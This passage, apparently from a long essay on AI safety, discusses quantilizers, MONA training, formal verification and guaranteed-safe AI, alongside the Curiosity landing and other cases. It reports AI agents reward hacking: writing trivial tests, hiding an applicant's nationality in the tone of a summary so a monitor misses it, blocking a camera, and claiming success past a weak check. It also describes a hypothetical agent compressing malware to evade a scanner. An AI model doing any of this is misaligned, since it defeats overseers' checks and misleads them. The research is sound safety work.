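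Criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed fundamental objections, such as the use of hand-picked data, next to many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, though both had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

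Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the team found similar faults when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

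Neither study is evidence of harm. The failures used up some computing and several days of experts' time, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive the graders. The agents failed to judge whether their work as a whole answered the question, which is a different problem from the hidden danger in CAST. The two problems can occur together, since an agent that can't tell whether a plan achieves its aim is unlikely to notice the plan's other effects.

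These weaknesses may not last. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research challenges. But in the same month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found fast progress in the abilities that such research requires (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Another METR report, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. This is compatible with the failures above, because agents can speed up research a great deal by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the results.

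### The Curiosity landing

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars on August 6, 2012, by a sequence of manoeuvres that nobody had carried out in full before. A capsule entered the atmosphere at almost 6 kilometres a second and steered itself while its heat shield slowed it. It opened a parachute at supersonic speed and dropped the heat shield. A frame with eight rocket engines then fell away from the parachute, braked, and lowered the 900-kilogram rover on nylon cords. When the wheels touched the ground, the frame cut the cords and flew off to crash at a safe distance. The landing took about seven minutes, and radio signals needed nearly fourteen minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could intervene.

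The engineers could not rehearse the whole landing. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's and the surface air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's. No place on Earth has both, and a full rehearsal would also have had to match the vehicle's arrival speed. Instead, they tested the parts separately under the conditions each would face. They opened full-size parachutes in a very large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, and lowered a rover on its cords in a test hall. When samples of the planned heat-shield material failed in jets of hot gas, they replaced the material.

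Engineers combined the results of these tests in computer models, using figures such as the drag of the parachute from the component tests and data on the Martian atmosphere from earlier missions. They then simulated the entire landing thousands of times, each time with slightly different winds, air densities and instrument errors, which let them see how a small deviation in one stage would affect the next. The rover landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of a target area 20 kilometres long. In 2021 NASA landed a second rover, Perseverance, with nearly the same system.

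So a new combination of parts can work the first time without a full trial. Landing on Mars this way was easier than preventing heart deaths, partly because the physics of falling, braking and heating was well understood and nothing on Mars would react to the plan. The capsule also discarded most parts after use, so fewer could interfere with later stages. And the engineers had to predict only one main outcome over seven minutes, whereas a drug acts for months on a body that nobody can model in as much detail.

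This approach can fail because of a small omission, as it probably did in an earlier landing. NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, just before it was due to land. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the ground, triggered the sensors meant to detect touchdown. They thought the software stored this signal and then shut off the engines about 40 metres up. As with the gas heater, every part worked as described. Engineers knew from tests that unfolding the legs could trigger the sensors, but the written requirements for the software did not mention it.

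### Famous failures and base rates

People remember CAST because it went so badly, and a collection of such cases greatly exaggerates how often sensible plans fail. If people carried out 1,000 plans made of familiar steps and 2% went seriously wrong, the 20 failures would lead to inquiries and appear in textbooks, while hardly anyone would write about the other 980. Estimating the risk of a new plan requires the base rate, the share of all similar plans that fail.

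Drug development has unusually good base rates because companies usually have to take drugs through the same phases in the same order. If about half of ordinary drugs pass Phase 1 and 29% to 40% of those pass Phase 2, only 15% to 20% pass both, even though every drug tested had looked promising in the laboratory. This is much better evidence than any single case that plausible reasoning about the body is unreliable. But most of the drugs that fail do too little good, and it is much rarer for a drug to more than double the death rate.

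Trials can also show that a treatment expected to do harm is useful. Doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure because these drugs weaken the heartbeat. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* points out that unexpected trial results led to their widespread use for this condition. Until then, patients had gone without a useful treatment because doctors had reasoned from the drugs' known effect.

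Selection can hide failures as well. The doctors who tested lorcainide in 1980 did not publish the results until 1993, after CAST. A survey of the published trials in the meantime would have missed nine deaths. Similarly, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an AI developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. The reruns in Epoch AI's test were the same kind of selection on a smaller scale.

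Even an honest count depends on which cases one considers similar. Before Curiosity, NASA had sent seven landers to Mars, not counting two small probes designed to hit the ground, and six had succeeded. The success rate is much lower if one includes every country's attempts, because the Soviet landers of the 1970s and Britain's Beagle 2 had all failed or stopped transmitting within minutes of landing. One could also argue that none of these earlier attempts was similar enough, because Curiosity's landing system was new.

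A short record of success doesn't prove that a system is reliable. Curiosity's landing system has worked in both attempts, but a system that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. NASA's confidence in the landing system has to come mainly from the component tests, the simulations and the measurements taken during the landings.

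## Whether familiar or approved steps make a safe plan

Testing a whole plan takes time and can do damage, so researchers have also proposed safeguards that act while an AI is choosing what to do. The quantilizer keeps an AI's choices close to what people would do. MONA trains an AI to take steps that an overseer expects to be useful. Neither requires anyone to recognize a harmful plan, but both reduce performance somewhat.

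### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 for cases in which a score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market. If its score counts only profit, the highest-scoring strategy might crash the market.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), and picks an action from that part at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest score.

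Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 trading plans, and the most profitable one would crash the market. The person would choose that plan one time in 1,000, and a maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose at random among the 100 most profitable plans, so it would cause a crash one time in 100, ten times as often as the person.

The same reasoning works for any base distribution. The actions the quantilizer keeps have probabilities that add up to *q*, so it multiplies each by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it can't rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm has a higher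 expected score.

The guarantee depends on the AI choosing its actions at random. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, considers an AI that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Even with the penalty, such an AI tends to settle on a single action. If that action has a hidden fault, the AI repeats it every time, and there is no limit on how much more harm it could do than a person would.

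Taylor's design also addresses the objection that an AI system aiming only for a "good enough" result could still build a maximizer to do the work, since that is an effective way to reach almost any target. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

### What happens when an agent chooses step by step

The factor of 1/*q* applies to one choice. An AI that chooses a whole plan at once makes only one choice, but an agent that quantilizes every step of an *n*-step plan makes *n* choices, and each can make the plan more likely.

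Suppose people take the first step of a plan with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. They carry out the whole plan with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. The agent is at most 1/*q* times as likely as people to take each step, so it can be up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely to carry out the whole plan. This holds for every plan, so expected harm can also rise by a factor of up to (1/*q*)ⁿ.

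For example, let *q* be 0.1 and suppose people would carry out a certain harmful sequence one time in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. The highest probability the sequence can have then depends on how the AI chooses:

| Steps in the sequence | AI chooses a whole plan | AI chooses each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 6 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
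| 8 | 1 in 10 million | No limit |

If the plan has six equally likely steps, people would take each one about 4.6% of the time. The agent could take each one up to 46% of the time, so it could complete all six about 1% of the time. With eight steps, the agent could complete the whole plan every time, and each step would still be one that people would take 10% of the time in the same situation.

These limits are worst cases and don't predict how often the harm will happen. The agent reaches the limit only if every step of the harmful sequence is among the highest-scoring options when it comes up. If only two of the six steps tend to score highly and the score is unrelated to the other four, the probability is at most one in a million. If any step scores badly, the agent never completes the sequence. The worst case is most plausible when the harm itself raises the score, as a crash would for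 a trader who had bet on falling prices.

The limit weakens so much with each step because steps can interact. If each step did harm independently of the others, the expected harm of each, and so the total, would rise by a factor of at most 1/*q*. The larger factor allows for harms that come only from a combination of steps, like the poisoning in the room with the gas heater. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes one choice after another.

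An agent could compensate by choosing less selectively. To hold the overall factor at 10 over six steps, it would have to keep the best 68% of the distribution at each step, since 0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.1. Over 100 steps it would have to keep almost 98%, so each choice would be hardly better than a person's.

### What the limit costs

Choosing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/*q*, but that limit applies to brilliant plans as well as harmful ones. Google estimated that a human had a one in ten thousand chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would play it at most one time in a thousand. To play it half the time, the quantilizer would need a *q* of 1/5,000 or less, and expected harm could then be 5,000 times the human level.

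Quantilizers limit new combinations of ordinary steps even more than they limit single surprising moves. If people would produce a sequence of ten ordinary steps one time in ten billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would produce it at most one time in a billion. It would do about as well as people do in the best tenth of their attempts, which may be very useful, but it would exclude nearly all the combinations that people have never tried.

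Carey therefore considers quantilizers suitable only for tasks where doing better than people by a small factor is enough. People must also have expressed everything important in the score or through their own behaviour, and the AI must not make rare, unscored benefits less common. Suppose a hospital scores its surgeons only on speed. For every 100 patients, their usual methods kill one and save ten who would otherwise have died. A quantilizer might choose methods that kill ten and save none. It would still be within its limit, because the limit covers the deaths but doesn't protect the lives saved.

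The higher score also has to be worth the extra risk. If human plans do one unit of hidden harm on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may do ten. Its plans would have to score more than nine units above the average human plan to guarantee a better overall result than imitation.

Human behaviour can be a dangerous standard. Doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide before CAST, so a plan to prescribe them would have looked normal, and even perfect imitation of doctors would have repeated their mistake.

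LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build. One difficulty is that a quantilizer needs a good estimate of what people would do, including in situations nobody has faced yet.

### Why a proof search can leave human habit behind

A proof search doesn't have to stay close to what people would write, because whether a proof checker accepts a step doesn't depend on how likely a person was to take it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each of which a mathematician would take one time in 1,000. The probability of a person writing the whole proof is 10⁻⁶⁰, far too low for a quantilizer with a useful limit to produce it in practice. The checker would still accept the proof if every step were valid, and searching through such unusual steps doesn't make a false theorem any more likely to pass.

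If people routinely follow a plan, that is indirect evidence that it is safe, because people have dropped many of the actions and combinations of actions that went badly. An agent that combines ordinary actions in a new way has much less of this evidence.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer expects to work

In MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method by Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer who thinks ahead scores each step, and the agent learns only from the score for its current step. The method doesn't require the agent to act like a person.

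Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ and so on, where *r*₁ is the reward for the current step and the others are rewards for later steps. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for a success many steps ahead, even if no person would see what the preparation is for. MONA removes the later rewards and favours the action with the highest *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

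At each step in training, the agent acts and the overseer scores the action without looking at its later consequences. The training program then adjusts the model using only this score, and the agent moves on. If the plan eventually succeeds, the earlier steps get no extra reward.

The overseer can put a lot of work into scoring an action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking the agent why its action is a good idea, or having people spend thousands of hours researching the likely effects. When an agent uses a computer, the overseer could also see the immediate result of each action, which would help avoid simple mistakes.

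### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The programming task described earlier shows why ignoring later rewards matters. The agent wrote tests and then code to pass them, and the score for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose careful tests and trivial tests both earn full marks for being correct, and the agent's code passes 70% of the careful tests but all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, careful tests earn 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 in total and trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to change how it writes tests.

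One of the problems was to sort a list. After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed. The agent trained with MONA called Python's sorting function instead. Both agents had received the same kinds of scores, and MONA's overseer had no special ability to detect trivial tests.

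Farquhar and colleagues also trained an agent to accept or reject invented loan applications. The agent first summarized each application, then made its decision using only the summary. A second model penalized any summary that hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers had labelled the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, whereas comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

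The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, though its summaries almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through tone. In the data, the correct decision was to accept the Welsh applicants and reject the English ones. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the agent wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that the same figures left "very little disposable income". A real loan officer could have written either sentence, and a reader who saw only one summary would have had little reason to object.

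The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. The penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally turned it into a reward, and the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid nationality in the tone. They think this is because the model was already reluctant to mention it openly.

The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the researchers wanted it to push in only one. The camera ended the game when it detected a box falling in. An agent could therefore use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes into the hole. This trick works only as a sequence of pushes, none of which is harmful by itself.

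For MONA, the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that solves the task in the intended way. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data they released. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA, where it did what the researchers wanted 99.9% of the time. MONA could also stop the cheating in an agent that had always cheated at the start of training.

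Farquhar and colleagues then let the agent consider more future steps. This tended to make it better at the task but more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent had to consider somewhat more steps to do well, but even with large errors, it did well without cheating for some numbers of steps.

### When the overseer is imperfect or looks at results

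The approval scores in the camera experiment came from a perfect solution, which nobody has for a real task. Heath replaced them with scores from a learned overseer made of two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of cheating, and the approval score was the first minus the second.

| Training method | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
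|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did neither in about 88% of cases, so it usually failed at the task. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole can't carry out a trick with two boxes, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly, or it might learn to cheat.

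Approval can also offer less protection when the overseer bases it on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the original model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this steered the copy towards the rewarded decision.

An overseer who relies on a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. If the overseer plays out the whole task and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

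This restriction partly conflicts with the lesson of CAST that people often need a trial to find out what a plan does. Developers can still run trials and review finished plans, and an overseer can learn from past cases. But if developers reward the agent's earlier steps based on a trial's outcome, they give it a reason to look for anything that makes the trial come out well, including tricks they can't see.

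*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's overview of its safety research, says that most methods for limiting optimization have not been tried in frontier AI systems, and that training with short-sighted approval is the exception. But the loan and programming experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model than today's, and each task had only two steps.

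### Superhuman results within an overseer's foresight

MONA can still produce superhuman results, because people can often recognize a good step that they would not have found. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the approval for each action is the true expected reward if an expert took over afterwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest approval then earns at least as much reward as the expert. Imitation can't improve on the expert in this way. If the approval instead assumed perfect play afterwards, MONA would find the best possible strategy.

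How much performance an agent loses under MONA therefore depends on what the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve, because the foresight behind it surprised people. An eleventh-century overseer who watched an agent build an air conditioner would see no reason to approve of the compressor. The agent could try to explain the physics, which might improve the overseer's judgment. But it could also use explanations to persuade the overseer of something false, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that asking for explanations can make this kind of cheating more likely.

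Unlike a quantilizer, MONA places no direct limit on how unusual a plan may be. An agent can combine steps in a way that no person would have tried, as long as the overseer sees the point of each step when the agent takes it. It may also work faster and at a larger scale than people can. But it has no incentive to learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't see, whether the strategy is harmful or extremely good.

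For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against accepting this drawback, because developers could usually detect bad behaviour and correct it, but they expected this to change. Suppose an agent whose job is to make money starts sending malicious software by email, and its developers add a scanner and penalize whatever it finds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would gain nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer thought compression was useful.

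### Harm that nobody foresees

MONA removes a reason for the agent to look for harmful plans that the overseer would miss, but it doesn't improve the overseer's forecasts. In 1987 a cardiologist as the overseer might well have approved of prescribing flecainide to heart attack survivors, and a MONA agent would have learned to prescribe it. The overseer of the heater plan could approve of sealing the gaps and then of lighting the heater. The gaps are already sealed when the overseer considers the second step, which gives the overseer another chance to notice the danger, but the overseer still has to think of the air supply.

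Taking the step that looks best to people each time may also lead to harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent might have acquired goals that differ from its reward. Such an agent could take a single step that commits its later selves to those goals. Reinforcement learning with MONA gives the agent no incentive to take that step, but doesn't rule it out.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect and prevent such tricks more easily than long schemes, and that developers should choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Very capable agents may need very short steps, because they could do a lot of damage in a single step. But shorter steps make it harder to see what each one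 contributes to the whole, and small steps can still add up to a large effect, as sealing one gap after another does.

Mathematics again needs less protection, because developers can reward an agent when the kernel accepts its finished formal proof, whatever anyone thought of the early steps. They still have to guard against faulty formal statements and bugs in the checker. If an overseer who shared Jacob Tsimerman's doubts about the approach that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture had scored its opening steps, the score would probably have been low, and an agent trained on such scores might have given up as he did.

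## Proofs about programs and physical systems

A system that acts in the world can have some of the security of a formal proof if engineers prove that it meets its specification in every situation their world model allows. For example, suppose the gas heater is in a room with a vent, and the world model assumes only that the vent lets in at least 50 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, that the heater and the people in the room together use at most 1 cubic metre of oxygen an hour, and that the air mixes evenly. The specification is that oxygen, which makes up 21% of fresh air, never falls below 19% of the air in the room.

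When the level reaches 19%, each cubic metre of incoming air contains 0.02 cubic metres more oxygen than the air it pushes out. At least 50 cubic metres come in every hour, so this adds at least 1 cubic metre of oxygen an hour, which is the most that the heater and the people can use. The level therefore can't fall any further. This short argument holds for rooms of every size and any pattern of turning the heater on and off, and no number of trials could cover all those cases.

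But the proof covers only the model of the room. If someone tapes over the vent, the first assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The specification may also omit something people care about. This one omits carbon monoxide, which a dirty burner can produce even in fresh air. If there is a 2% chance that the room will differ from the model this winter, and a 1% chance of harm that the specification doesn't cover, the overall risk is at most 3%, and improving the proof can't lower that figure.

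### Two operating systems

Software suits step-by-step proof because computers follow exact rules. The best-known case is seL4, an operating system core that controls memory and keeps programs separate. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools.

The researchers also listed their assumptions. They assumed the correctness of the compiler, which translates C into machine code, the processor, the code that starts the machine, and a few hundred lines in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. For some processors, later work proved that the machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. The proofs still don't rule out that a program could learn a secret from how long another program takes. Even so, in tests for the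 US military research agency DARPA, hackers who controlled one program on an unmanned helicopter running seL4 could not take over the flight controls.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) goes further with a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The proof is about the bytes of the finished program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. Its world model adds descriptions of shared memory, a disk and power failures to the official formal description of RISC-V, a family of processors.

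One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the computer can print only `hello world` or one of the error messages on a list, regardless of the order in which its eight processor cores do their work. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, for an operating system of 6,657 lines, and the project took 102 days. AI agents did much of the writing. A proof assistant checked the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read it, but they planned it in detail. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

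The theorem rules out wrong output but doesn't guarantee any output, though running the system confirms that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out information leaks between programs. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description of the processor. If nobody had noticed the bug in the description, the proof could have been valid for a processor that differs from the ones actually made.

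### The lean-zip bugs

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. They proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break it. He removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that Claude wouldn't learn the software was verified and give up early. Claude then ran lean-zip more than 105 million times on random and deliberately malformed input.

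It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. The largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, after which it starts again at 0. A malicious 156-byte file can be labelled as containing 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data. The sum is then 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. Such errors can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory.

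The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. The agents had proved nothing about this part, which accepted whatever file size was stated in a header, ran out of memory and crashed. Years earlier, tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core, had likewise found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization steps.

The theorem about decompression would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged, because "decompressing" would then return the original. Lean-zip does make files smaller, but this theorem doesn't require it to.

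### How well AI writes verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus, the tool used for Rust, leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model must write more of the proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the figures are not a precise comparison of the languages.

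Newer results depend heavily on the test. *VeriContest* (2026) consists of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. In May the strongest model wrote correct code from a plain description 97.51% of the time, but correct specifications only 57.16% of the time. Given the specification and the code, it produced an acceptable proof for 13.82% of the problems.

Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems using a tool they develop at the company Asymptotic. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and experiment in Lean between submissions, while the earlier figure is for a single attempt in Verus. But the newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement, because Opus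 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest published proofs when it used Verus and the benchmark's own procedure.

The translation into Lean could also introduce errors. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. For the rest, Serbanuta and colleagues relied on reviews by an AI agent, which covered only a sample of some groups. The reviews found no specification that was wrong or too weak.

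Whole software projects are harder to prove correct than single functions. In *Vero*, a benchmark of 43 projects that Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean, the best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, because a project counts only if every specification has a proof. The missing proofs tended to rely on the same few facts about the whole project, which the agent had not discovered. The graders rejected 14% of its remaining specifications as cheating.

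| Test | What the AI received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust, 27% in Lean |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Specification and code, one attempt | 13.82% |
| Vero, August 2026 | Specifications for a whole project | 27 of 43 projects |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Specification and code, up to 40 submissions | All 1,325 theorems |

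### Verified code that does the wrong thing

A high success rate says little if the specifications are weak. The following Dafny program claims to find the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and it requires only that the result not be negative. The program always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A good specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The first condition alone would still allow wrong answers such as 3, and the second alone would allow ones such as 1,000.

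*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is by reproducing a published method for generating verified code and running it on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but about 95% of those had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had no general statement of what they should compute, though it still established other properties, such as that they terminate. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a program can state a useful condition without such a reference, so this last figure measures form rather than meaning.

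They also tested their own system, which makes this reference compulsory. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were right, those programs met their specifications but not the users' requirements.

Agents sometimes have good reason to exploit what a specification omits. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The results were correct, and the specifications did not require speed. Errors in security software can be more serious. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of writing such software with AI agents, describes an encryption routine that passed every proof requirement even though it derived its keys in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

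### Evaluators that return a score

AlphaEvolve uses a score instead of a specification. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores it.

A good score proves more for some problems than for others. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can prove that the new method works by multiplying out its formulas. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google first tested this rule in a simulator on past workloads. The test covers only those workloads, so the rule could do worse on a pattern of jobs that has never occurred.

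A search can also find faults in the evaluator. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems. In one, they used it to look for arrangements of points in which certain distances were equal. To allow for rounding, their evaluator counted distances as equal if they differed only slightly. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances were close enough to pass without being equal.

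The danger grows with the number of candidates. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes one bad candidate in a million. A search through ten bad candidates will almost certainly produce no false passes, but a search through ten million will produce about ten on average. If these also get the highest scores, the search will select them over correct solutions. A proof that covers all inputs removes the errors that come from testing too few of them, but a search can still exploit a gap in the specification, just as it can exploit a gap in a score.

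### Aircraft on a collision course

Researchers have proved results about physical motion in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It takes its advice from a large table that engineers compute in advance. In 2015 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University worked out when such advice is safe, and proved the result with software for reasoning about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

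The world model consists of equations of motion and assumptions about the pilots. In a simplified version, the other aircraft flies level at the same height and will come within 500 feet horizontally in 20 seconds. The specification requires at least 100 feet of vertical separation by then. ACAS X advises a climb at 25 feet a second. If the pilot responds within 5 seconds and accelerates upwards to that rate at a quarter of normal gravity, the aircraft will have climbed at least 336 feet by then. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, it will have climbed only about 86 feet, which violates the specification. The equations are the same in both cases, so the guarantee depends on the assumption about the pilot's response time.

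The team compared its theorem with the table in the then-current version of ACAS X and found situations in which the advice was not safe under the model. The method is useful even to engineers who doubt the model, because advice that fails under favourable assumptions is worth rechecking.

A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how such an assumption can fail. The system that ACAS X is meant to replace issued advice for one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend. They did so while the second crew also descended, following the system's advice, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it.

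### Proposals for controlling advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending this approach to everything that powerful AI could use to do harm. They call for software and hardware that come with proofs of compliance. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

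In his talk, Tegmark suggests using powerful neural networks to discover algorithms but not to control systems directly. The network would write what it has learned as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. He argues that if a brilliant researcher invented a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, we would ask for the code and verify it instead of putting the researcher at the controls.

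David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarizes and defends it. Before a powerful AI system's output can affect the world, a verifier checks whether it meets a safety specification under a world model, and blocks it if not. The guarantee may be a limit on probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component overheats. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows and switches to a simpler backup if they diverge.

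The backup also makes the verifier's job easier. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring a power grid to a safe state after the AI's next few actions, rather than that the AI will keep the grid stable for a year. The check then repeats. This works where things go wrong slowly enough for the backup to take over, but it offers little protection against an irreversible action.

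Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop such systems, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* sets out beliefs behind the programme. One is that advanced AI may exploit conditions nobody has experienced, which would make ordinary testing unreliable. Another is that people will eventually be able to build and audit models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. That is far more than anyone has modelled so far.

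### Objections about the world model

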